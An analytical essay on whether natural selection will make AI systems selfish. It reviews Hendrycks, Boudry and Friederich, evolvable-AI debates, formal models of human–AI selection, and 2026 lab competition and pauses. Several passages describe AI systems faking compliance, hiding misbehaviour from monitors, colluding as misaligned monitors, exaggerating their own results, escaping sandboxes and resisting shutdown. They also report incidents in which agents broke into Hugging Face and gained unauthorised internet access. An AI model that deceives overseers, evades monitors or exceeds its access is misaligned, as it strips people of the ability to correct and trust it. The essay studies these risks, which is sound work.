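The last hope is that more intelligent systems will reason their way to morality. Hendrycks argues that this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AI systems act on them. He thinks the second condition is far from certain. An AI maximising pleasure might replace people with digital minds that feel more of it.

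This argument is most convincing for AI systems that no longer depend on people. In 2023 they depended on people for electricity, chips and money, and a company could drop a model that treated its customers badly. The second premise therefore applies mainly to a later stage, and how AI reaches that stage depends on choices made while people can still withhold those resources.

Hendrycks describes the extreme result of this process as "fitness maximizers", AI systems that rewrite their own values until they care only about spreading. Systems that keep any other value would lose ground to them. This is close to what Bostrom feared for uploads in 2004. Christiano's reply to Critch, that those who care about people can also invest in growth first, applies here too.

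### Objectives, internal safety and institutions

Hendrycks proposes three kinds of remedy and expects none of them to be enough alone. The first is to give AI systems better objectives in training, which is difficult because systems find loopholes. In one experiment, an AI agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle through the same three targets for points and never finished the course. To avoid committing an AI to a single moral theory, he suggests a simulated "moral parliament". If people think utilitarianism has a 40 percent chance of being right, it gets 40 percent of the delegates, who bargain and vote with the rest.

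The second is internal safety, which means controlling or inspecting what happens inside a system. One version is an artificial conscience, a separate module that examines the actions an agent is considering and blocks the immoral ones. Researchers could also study a model's inner workings for signs of deception, but this check can fail if the system believes its own false claims. As an example of self-deception in people, Hendrycks cites a survey in which 94 percent of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field.

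The third kind is institutional. He wants governments to regulate AI much as they regulate aviation, and to negotiate treaties. He also proposes an "AI Leviathan", a group of AI systems that would band together against any system trying to dominate the others, as people sometimes do against a would-be tyrant. The group would fail if one system were stronger than all the rest combined, and would be disastrous if it turned on people.

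In terms of the Price equation, better objectives and internal checks work mainly through transmission, because developers use them to change each new system's traits. Institutions can change the covariance by making harmful traits unprofitable. Hendrycks doubts that developers can do enough on their own while rivals can sell less scrupulous systems. He therefore urges companies and countries to cooperate to end the competitive pressure. He also advises against giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, since rights would limit people's power to decide which systems survive.

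### Cowen's objection

The economist Tyler Cowen replied in April 2023 with a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He mainly objected that the paper had no formal model, although evolutionary biology and economics have many. He also attributed to Hendrycks a probability of doom above 80 percent and asked what could justify it.

The complaint is serious because Hendrycks argues that earlier accounts of AI risk depended on some flaw in training, whereas Lewontin's conditions guarantee that selection will operate, so the risk becomes "a question of degree". Judging the degree requires quantities, but the paper doesn't estimate how strong selection is or how closely harmful traits are linked to success. The conditions also don't determine which traits selection will favour. It could just as well favour honest systems if buyers can recognise them.

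Cowen wanted a model of AI selection to include users' preferences and contracts. He expected people, at least early on, to copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, and he doubted that most people want ruthless assistants. Economists who study contracts ask how an employer can get good work from someone whose effort is hard to observe, usually by tying pay to results. Cowen suggested on Marginal Revolution that such contracts might work perfectly if AI systems don't mind risk. If they dislike risk, they will shirk somewhat, and if they shirk altogether, people may stop investing in them.

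The point about contracts is the weaker of the two, because it assumes that an employer can offer an AI system something that would motivate it. The point about pleasing people also has a limit, since a system can please its users without serving them well. Hendrycks had listed usefulness to the user first among the traits that help AI spread, and the appearance of usefulness second. He warned that training on human approval could reward sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

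An appendix to the July 2023 version of the paper argues that people who choose between AI systems are often under competitive pressure, and so choose systems that keep them in business over the safest ones. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside give a real example in their 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and adopted a profit-making structure in 2019 to raise money. Some of its safety-minded employees left and founded Anthropic, which also came to see commercial products as necessary. This history is good evidence of pressure on developers but weaker evidence of selection, because both organisations changed course deliberately and neither replaced a more cautious rival.

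On the podcast, the host raised a point similar to Cowen's, asking whether buyers would demand safety, as they do with self-driving cars. Hendrycks agreed that cars have to be extremely reliable, but said that people accept chatbots and search engines that are merely reasonable most of the time. He told the Future of Life Institute that he was not predicting a race to the bottom, but expected safety to fall to the lowest level a company could get away with, which would vary by market. This claim is more moderate than the paper's title suggests, and it implies that buyers and regulators have considerable influence over the result.

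Harris's 2026 model addresses the first of Cowen's complaints. It is formal and builds human choice into its definition of fitness, but it doesn't vindicate the 2023 paper, since it doesn't guarantee that even average fitness will rise. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, takes the disagreement about human choice further by comparing AI development to the domestication of animals.

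## Whether human control over copying blocks the argument

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for selection. But against Hendrycks, they think it resembles the breeding of dogs more than the evolution of wolves, and breeders can select for docility. Dogs also meet the three conditions, since they differ in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs have far more offspring than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people have tended to kill aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding.

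Their test for domestication is whether people control reproduction. They argue that AI systems pass this test so far, since developers decide which models to build, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. They also expect developers to remove systems that show signs of deceit or power-seeking, which would select against those traits.

In their view, Hendrycks's argument relies on two meanings of "natural selection". He uses Lewontin's broad definition, which includes deliberate breeding, to show that selection will act on AI. But his warning about selfishness draws on blind selection, in which nobody chooses what to copy. Selection occurs in both cases, but whether someone is choosing affects which traits spread. The word "selfish" is similarly ambiguous, because in the biologist's sense it applies even to a harmless cocker spaniel whose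 floppy ears lead breeders to copy its genes.

Boudry and Friederich point out that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control over which ones it copies. Human control over copying therefore doesn't rule out harmful selection, because the outcome depends on what the people in control reward.

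### How Darwinian AI development is

Boudry and Friederich borrow the idea of "Darwinian spaces" from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith to explain why AI differs from wild animals. Each dimension of such a space is one way a population can resemble a textbook case of natural selection more or less closely, such as how accurate copying is or how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on accident. Slime moulds are some distance from the textbook case because they have no clear divide between generations. Most computer viruses are too, because they copy themselves but don't mutate.

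AI development differs from textbook natural selection in several ways. Engineers sometimes make large jumps or design a system from scratch, whereas organisms mostly change in small steps. Developers also borrow ideas from rivals, so one system can descend from several lineages. Most importantly, people with some foresight direct both the changes and the selection among variants. Boudry and Friederich consider the selection more important, because an intelligent selector could decide what spreads even if every change were random.

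They also argue that selection weakens as lineages mix, but this is less clear. Bacteria often pick up genes from one another and still evolve resistance to antibiotics. When AI companies imitate one another, they reduce the differences that selection needs, but imitation can also spread a harmful, profitable practice through the industry faster than if companies without it had to go bankrupt first.

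### Markets as breeders

Nobody controls the AI market the way an owner controls a kennel. Each company controls its own models, but customers decide which models prosper, and the combined result may be something nobody wanted. Boudry and Friederich respond with the examples of aviation and nuclear power. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. An airline that neglects safety can go out of business. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures that led to costly settlements and contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear reactors also became safer, although some early critics had predicted that competition would erode safety standards.

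These examples show that competition can reward safety. But both industries also had strict regulation, so the examples don't show that customers alone would be enough. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate. Nuclear regulators can focus on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, while AI could cause harm in ways nobody has listed.

Engineers also understand reactors far better than they understand the inside of an AI model. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics, although their crops, including potatoes, sometimes turned out poisonous. Because a potato can poison people without having selfish drives, the comparison weakens Hendrycks's claim about selfishness, but it doesn't suggest that opaque AI is safe.

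Unlike a dog, an AI system might work out what its breeders are selecting for. If it already had selfish aims, it could hide them until people approved it for release. Boudry and Friederich object that this argument is close to circular, because the deceit presupposes the selfishness that selection was meant to explain. For the explanation to be Darwinian, they say, selfishness would have to build up over many generations of AI without developers noticing and selecting against it.

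The charge of circularity is too strong, because selection explains why a variant spreads, not how it first arose. If training occasionally produces a system that behaves well only when tested, that system will pass the tests, as Christiano argued in 2019. But Boudry and Friederich are right that one deceptive system is not yet an evolutionary trend.

### Going feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do, and the copies varied, people would lose control of reproduction. An animal population that escapes human control over its breeding "goes feral". Feral AI systems would compete for computing time and money, and after many generations they might seek dominance and resist shutdown. Boudry and Friederich therefore want people to keep control over every decision to copy and distribute AI.

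Even then, they doubt that blind evolution would take over. Intelligent systems could plan their own successors, and superintelligent ones would have little reason to rely on slow trial and error. This may be correct, but it is not very reassuring, because people would have lost control either way and the outcome would depend on the systems' plans.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published a paper on evolvable AI in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Its abstract, reprinted in the Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. The paper distinguishes a *breeder scenario*, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an *ecosystem scenario*, in which selection arises from an open environment.

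In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, published in Quillette, Boudry welcomed the distinction because it closely matches his own between domestic and feral AI. He also agreed that people debating AI risk focus too much on the threshold of human-level intelligence. An evolving system could be dangerous well below that level, as viruses are.

The two sides disagree about how secure the breeder's control is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that breeding for cognitive ability, unlike breeding for milk or size, weakens that control. Giving more milk doesn't help a cow escape, but an AI system that writes better code and makes better plans is also better equipped to get around restrictions. This argument is about ability and doesn't show that such systems will tend to escape. It suggests that a breeder's mistakes become more serious, and perhaps harder to notice, as the systems improve.

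Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also worry about speed. HUN-REN says evolvable AI could pass on what it has learned and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations. An article in Stuff describes how a language model might do this by predicting which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then finding suitable code and adding it to itself. Boudry and Friederich treat design and borrowing as signs that AI evolution is not very Darwinian, but Müller and his colleagues think the same features make it more dangerous.

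### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry published a commentary in PNAS in July 2026, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry replied. According to *Reply to Boudry* (2026), he accepted that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thought they had overstated how close it was. They appealed to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

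In his rejoinder, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that the principle counts the risks of a new technology but tends to ignore the harm of going without it. He blames the principle for opposition to nuclear power that prolonged the use of fossil fuels, causing tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. He allows that a principle for avoiding catastrophes might apply to AI if the dangers are as bad as some experts say. The probability of catastrophe remains in dispute, and neither side estimates it.

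The authors also argued that people will increasingly have to judge AI by its outward behaviour because they won't understand its inner workings. Boudry replies that dog breeders have always worked this way. The comparison holds only if behaviour under inspection predicts behaviour elsewhere well. Breeders live with their dogs for years, whereas a developer may test a model for weeks before millions of people use it in situations the tests never covered.

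Boudry is closer to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry on policy than the tone of their exchange suggests. HUN-REN reports that the three want central human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", and Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. He still thinks AI evolution in the wild might be less catastrophic than they fear, since parasites almost never wipe out their hosts. If feral AI appears, he would use domesticated AI to hunt it down.

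Neither side says exactly where breeding ends and an ecosystem begins. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators cannot use the distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" of the whole system around a model. This seems sensible, because a company can control every copy of a model and still let agents built on it change their own instructions and tools.

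### Whether deception serves an interest

Much of the rejoinder concerns what it means for an AI system to deceive. Boudry quotes the three authors' claim that deception already emerges from training and that AI systems may soon use it to gain leverage over people. He answers that deception in biology serves an interest. A moth with misleading wing patterns does not know it is fooling anyone, but the genes behind the patterns spread when the deception works. He argues that a deployed chatbot has no such interest, because its future copies do not depend on whether anyone believes it. He therefore considers its apparent deception no more real than its declarations of love.

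Boudry draws on an essay about AI and evolution by Eric Drexler, who proposed comprehensive AI services in 2019. Drexler argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, and that whole systems do not struggle to survive as organisms do. He adds that one AI product may start dozens of models for brief tasks, with no lasting entity that coordinates them, which makes it hard to say what would have an interest in surviving.

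This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary training will produce a survival instinct, but a weaker reason to doubt that deceptive behaviour will spread. Developers keep the parameters and training methods whose results they like, so a habit of misleading people can spread if it improves those results. Suppose a chatbot exaggerates how well it has done a job, users rate the answer highly, and the developer trains the next model on those ratings. The habit then has the feedback loop that Boudry considers missing, even though the chatbot gains nothing.

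One reader of Boudry's post interpreted the behavior of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 as self-preservation. But agents may also evade detection simply because it helps them finish a task.

### A model in which people rescue helpful AI

Two formal models from November 2026 focus on how accurately people reward or punish AI systems rather than on who controls copying. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI lineages whose copies share parameters and equipment, so one failure can hit them all at once. In each generation, a copy either uses part of its resources to help people or uses all of them to replicate itself. After a failure, people try to restore the copies that helped.

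Helping can then work as insurance. A lineage that never helps grows fastest in good times, but it may die out at the first failure. If people offer no other rewards, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

where p is the chance of a failure in each generation and c is the cost of helping, as a fraction of a copy's resources. The accuracy s is the probability that people restore a helpful copy, and they restore an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. The ratio a compares the AI's ability to restore itself with what people can provide. If the formula gives a result below 0 or above 1, f is 0 or 1. The formula requires s to be above one half, because at one half people favour nobody and helping never pays.

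Suppose the chance of failure is 2 percent and helping puts a copy at a 10 percent disadvantage. With perfect accuracy and no self-restoration, selection favours copies that help 20 percent of the time. It favours copies that never help if accuracy drops below about 86 percent or, even with perfect accuracy, once the AI can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can. If people also reward helpful copies in good times by enough to offset the disadvantage, selection favours copies that always help.

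The model therefore partly supports the domestication view, but only while AI needs people and people can tell which systems deserve help. Lo and Zhao show that both conditions can weaken. A growing AI population may leave too little human support for each system. Checking AI systems also takes effort, and people who don't check still benefit when others do, so fewer people may do it.

They then add direct human control, which is closer to what Boudry and Friederich describe. People cut the replication of any system they judge to be serving itself, but they judge wrongly 10 percent of the time. Complying reduces a system's growth by 10 percent, faking compliance by 15 percent and escaping control by 20 percent. The table gives each type's growth as a fraction of what it would be without these reductions or any penalties.

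| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Fakes compliance | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Compliance wins at the moderate penalty, but faking wins at the severe one, because the penalty sometimes falls on honest systems by mistake but never on successful fakes. In this example, compliance wins only for penalties between about 12 and 56 percent. If the judgements were never wrong, severe penalties would do no harm. If faking were less burdensome than complying, no penalty would make compliance win. Lo and Zhao cite a real parallel, a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which penalising misbehaviour visible in a model's written reasoning led the model to hide the misbehaviour.

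In the model, change is faster when selection no longer favours any helping. If control ends, people stop distinguishing between systems, and helping reduces a system's copying by 5 percent, the ratio of fully helpful to fully self-directed systems falls to about 8 percent of its starting value after 50 AI generations. Where selection still favours some helping, change is slow because variants close to the best mix grow at almost the same rate. In three simulated cases, the median time to get close to that mix was between 600 and 2,200 AI generations. Lo and Zhao count a generation as one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. At six months each, this would take 300 to 1,100 years.

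Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, because nobody has good estimates of the quantities involved. The model also leaves out the companies that decide which systems to keep.

### A model of bargaining and sanctions

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks whether people and AI could stay on good terms because they need each other. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both sides mutualism. In his model, people and AI divide a fixed amount of resources. The AI may care about people to some degree, and it may or may not need them to be productive.

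An AI that doesn't care about people will give them no more than their cooperation is worth to it, unless they can threaten it with losses. If the AI would keep 90 percent of its productivity without people, it will give them at most 10 percent of the resources. If people need more than that to be as well off as they were before AI, exchange alone will leave them worse off. Mohseni assumes that AI will depend less on people as it becomes more capable. That assumption may be wrong if people keep finding new tasks that AI cannot do.

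He then divides the AI population into variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave a share x to people, while misaligned variants leave nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned variants spread when σq is less than x. If aligned variants leave 20 percent to people and a sanction removes half of a misaligned variant's resources, monitors must catch misaligned variants at least 40 percent of the time to stop them from spreading.

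The result changes when the monitors are AI systems from the same population, because every misaligned monitor lowers the chance of detection. In this example, if monitors would catch 80 percent of cheaters in a fully aligned population, misaligned variants die out if they start as less than half of the population and take over if they start as more than half. Boudry's plan to use domesticated AI against feral AI would face this problem unless the domesticated AI came from a separate source.

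Mohseni counts developers' decisions to retire a system as sanctions and cites Boudry and Friederich for the comparison with domestication. But he thinks people would be the domesticated side if AI no longer needed them and controlled their reproduction. He notes that the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

He compares simulations with slow, medium and fast selection as AI becomes more capable. Faster selection ends the mutually beneficial period sooner, and removing the sanctions ends it sooner still. The period lasts longer if the quality of evaluation holds steady as capability rises. The simulations show the order of events but not their dates. They also assume that keeping resources from people helps a variant spread, which may be false for a product whose customers can leave.

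### The sizes of the selection and transmission terms

Boudry and Friederich rely on people to control both terms of the Price equation. In their account, removing dangerous systems makes the covariance between harmful traits and fitness negative, and redesign corrects the next generation. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect people to lose control of both terms as AI becomes more capable.

In Mohseni's condition, the sign of the selection term can depend on how often misaligned variants are caught. Suppose half the AI population is aligned and grows by a factor of 0.8 because it leaves people 20 percent of its resources. Misaligned variants lose half their resources when caught. If monitors catch 80 percent of them, they grow by a factor of 0.6, and the selection term for misalignment is about −0.07. If monitors catch only 20 percent, they grow by a factor of 0.9, and the term is about +0.03.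 Developers could still hold misalignment steady in the second case by making each misaligned variant about 5.6 percent less misaligned in every round. So harmful traits can spread even when developers control every copy, if their checks are poor and their corrections are small.

Boudry and Friederich are probably right that deliberate redesign has outweighed selection among whole AI systems so far. But a large transmission term, which reflects that redesign, is only as safe as the redesign's goal. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways a population can adapt after its environment changes. Selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare. Inherited learning avoids this problem. When learning is effective enough, the fastest way is for agents to generate many variants of themselves and keep the best, which resembles the self-improvement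 that worries Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. But if the agents measure success against the wrong target, a wider search leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner. In this model, natural selection acting on real outcomes can eventually correct the mistake, though perhaps slowly.

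## Several leading laboratories instead of one

Boudry and Friederich compare AI developers to breeders who decide which systems to copy, but several companies are doing this at once, and they compete for customers, staff and investors. This rivalry might explain why the selection argument revived, because the argument is weak when one developer is far ahead.

The number of developers matters less than how far apart they are in progress. A company with a two-year lead can spend six months on extra safety testing and still have the best model at the end. Customers who dislike its models have nothing as good to switch to, so the company's own intentions largely determine what its systems are like. If the nearest rival is only three months behind, the same testing would put the company three months behind that rival.

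Close rivalry makes selection stronger, but competition can also reward safety, as it seems to have done in aviation. The selection argument is a reason to expect harm only if rivalry makes developers less careful.

### How often the lead changes

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into one measure of what language models can do, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and by mid-2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

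These figures count models, so the total also rises when a company beats its own record. The table shows Epoch AI's list of the first four record-holders among reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

| Model | Company | Release | Score | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
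| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |

Only two of the three record changes here were from one company to another. The next holder, o3-pro, was again an OpenAI model. In both changes between companies, the two models' ranges overlap, so the newer model may not have been better. The count of 17 therefore overstates how often one laboratory displaced another, but the laboratories were at least as close as it suggests.

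Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps of four to 14 months, so an American laboratory that pauses for a few weeks risks losing its place to another American laboratory long before a Chinese one catches up.

Rapid changes in which company had the best model can't have started the revival, though they may have helped to sustain it. Hendrycks published his paper in the month GPT-4 came out, and no company had a better model for about a year afterwards. The specialists' discussion took place even earlier, from 2019 to 2021. Readers in 2023 could see companies racing, but not yet several companies with equally good models.

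The race has continued since Epoch AI's count. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article from Tech Trenches, dates the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to 9 November 2026. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) on the website Freedom Bunker. Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents.

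Money may be a better measure of a laboratory's fitness than ability, because it buys chips and staff. OpenAI's revenue rose by about half to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while its operating loss reached $10.9 billion, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A company that spends twice what it earns can keep growing for as long as investors expect it to win later. Investors therefore do much of the selecting among laboratories, and customers have less power to punish a careless one than they would in an industry funded by its sales.

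### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The clearest sign that rivalry affects safety conduct is a change in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

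Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment. It relies instead on a roadmap for safety work and on risk reports, with rules for external review. It also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic cited competition as a reason for narrowing its safety pledge. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also said that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic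 eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic's main reason is itself a selection argument, that careful developers who pause will lose influence and the industry will become less careful on average. But relaxing a rule can also lower the average, and sooner. If four companies are the same size, and one is fully careful while the other three are not careful at all, average care weighted by size is 0.25. If the careful company pauses while its rivals grow by 10 percent, its share of the market, and therefore average care, falls to about 0.23. If it instead avoids the pause by giving up a fifth of its care, its share stays the same but the average falls to 0.20 at once. It would take about three such pauses to lower the average that far.

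The example leaves out Anthropic's best reply, which is that a leading company can persuade others to be more careful. It also treats care as a single quantity, although the new policy added some requirements while removing the pledge. But it shows that "we would only lose ground" isn't enough to justify a weaker rule, because the justification depends on how much ground the company would lose and how much care it would give up to keep it.

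In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. If they are right, the damage extends beyond Anthropic, because laboratories have less reason to make demanding promises when they expect their rivals to drop theirs.

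In terms of the Price equation, this change belongs to the transmission term, because Anthropic revised its own rules when it expected to fall behind and was not replaced by a less careful company. Rivalry can therefore lead companies to lower their standards deliberately, before selection has removed any of them. Anthropic's statements are good evidence of this, though a company that gives up a burdensome promise has an obvious interest in blaming its competitors.

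### The pauses of 2026

Later that year, developers did slow down. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They said the world lacked the tools for a deliberate slowdown and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

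After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI reported that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

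In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days.

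Between the two pauses, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. But he said limits on the speed of progress would depend on companies coordinating, with help from governments. He argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead.

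The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Huamani and Chan's *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles to acting on that agreement. The laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. By early December there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to an Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026).

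On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic had also stopped using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones until 14 days after its training ended.

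### Could the companies afford to pause?

The pauses are evidence against the strongest form of the selection argument, in which competition leaves developers no choice. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back valuable work without waiting for a rival to do the same. Neither business visibly suffered. OpenAI's revenue grew by half in a quarter that contained nearly all of both pauses, and Anthropic's share sale, the largest in history, came after it decided on its delay.

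But those sales came from models the companies had already trained. A pause in training costs a company most when its next model arrives late, so the 2026 figures can't include the full cost. The pauses were also short. OpenAI's two add up to 25 days, about half the time a typical model spends at the top of Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's lasted six weeks, nearly as long as a typical model stays at the top. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

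Outsiders can't check how much Anthropic gave up. The original start date was never public, and Tech Trenches points out that the company is the only source for both the plan and the delay. The newsletter accepts that there was some delay, since Anthropic had told investors in October about one of more than a month, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk. In the same document, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

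The companies also had selfish reasons to pause. OpenAI had just seen its agents attack other firms, and Anthropic was protecting its most valuable property from thieves. A developer that cared only about profit might have done much the same. The pauses would be stronger evidence that companies can resist competitive pressure if a company had continued its pause while losing customers to a rival.

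Anthropic pauses briefly without waiting for its rivals to do the same, but sceptics who say that developers will slow down only if their rivals do are closer to the truth about longer pauses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next one, while Anthropic, acting alone, waits 14 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how cautious one company thinks it can be without its rivals, though Amodei also describes the 14-day rule as an experiment.

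Even a law might not be enough if it applied in only one country. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because small developers cannot absorb the fixed costs of compliance as large laboratories can. If he is right, the rules would weaken competition partly by reducing the number of developers.

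The evidence so far suggests that rivalry limits how long a laboratory will slow down alone and makes open-ended promises hard to keep, but that a laboratory can still pause for several weeks, especially when it has an incident to deal with or property to protect.

### Selection among a handful of companies

A few leading laboratories are enough to create a race, but they are a poor population for natural selection. Companies that compete for the same staff tend to copy one another, which reduces the differences that selection depends on.

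Amodei uses this copying to promote safety. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few such conversations. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks it can counteract the "very real" commercial race to the bottom. The approach works better for a leading company, so Anthropic has a reason to stay near the front. thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well.

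With so few companies, any remaining selection is hard to distinguish from luck. Even if caution had no effect on growth, the most cautious of four laboratories would have a one in four chance of growing the slowest.

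## Doubts about a sudden takeoff

Population-level selection arguments may also have revived because AI risk researchers came to doubt that takeoff would be fast. Competition between laboratories can shape AI only while it lasts, and a fast takeoff might end it within weeks. If powerful AI arrives gradually, competition has years to shape it.

Speed matters because it multiplies any lead. Suppose one country is six months ahead of its rivals. If AI doubles the pace of weapons research, the lead equals a year of progress at the old pace, and the rivals can probably cope. If AI makes research 400 times faster, the lead equals two centuries. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* likewise argues that if a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, whoever first develops human-level AI will probably gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability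 to impose its will on everyone else. Such a country could make itself a singleton.

Researchers now often call a takeoff of a few years slow. According to AI Impacts, Bostrom used the word in *Superintelligence* for a takeoff of decades or centuries, and called one of months or years moderate. A few years doesn't leave much time for selection. The flattering chatbot, which starts with 1 percent of the market and grows 10 percent faster than its rival in each cycle, reaches about 24 percent in a three-year takeoff if a cycle lasts a month, but only 1.3 percent if a cycle lasts a year.

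### Critch's fast stories

Critch argued in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* that a fast takeoff would not remove the danger, because harmful competitive processes can arise "irrespective of the speed" of the people or machines that carry them out. In the fast version of his production web scenario, five automated trading organisations exist by day 30, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. In the second year, three of them build factories that each take about six hours to assemble and produce five more factories per day.

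A fast takeoff can include many rounds of selection if copying speeds up too, as Hendrycks also argued about generations. But in Critch's story, the three organisations agree to divide the Earth to avoid a conflict. While that pact holds, it has much the same effect as a singleton.

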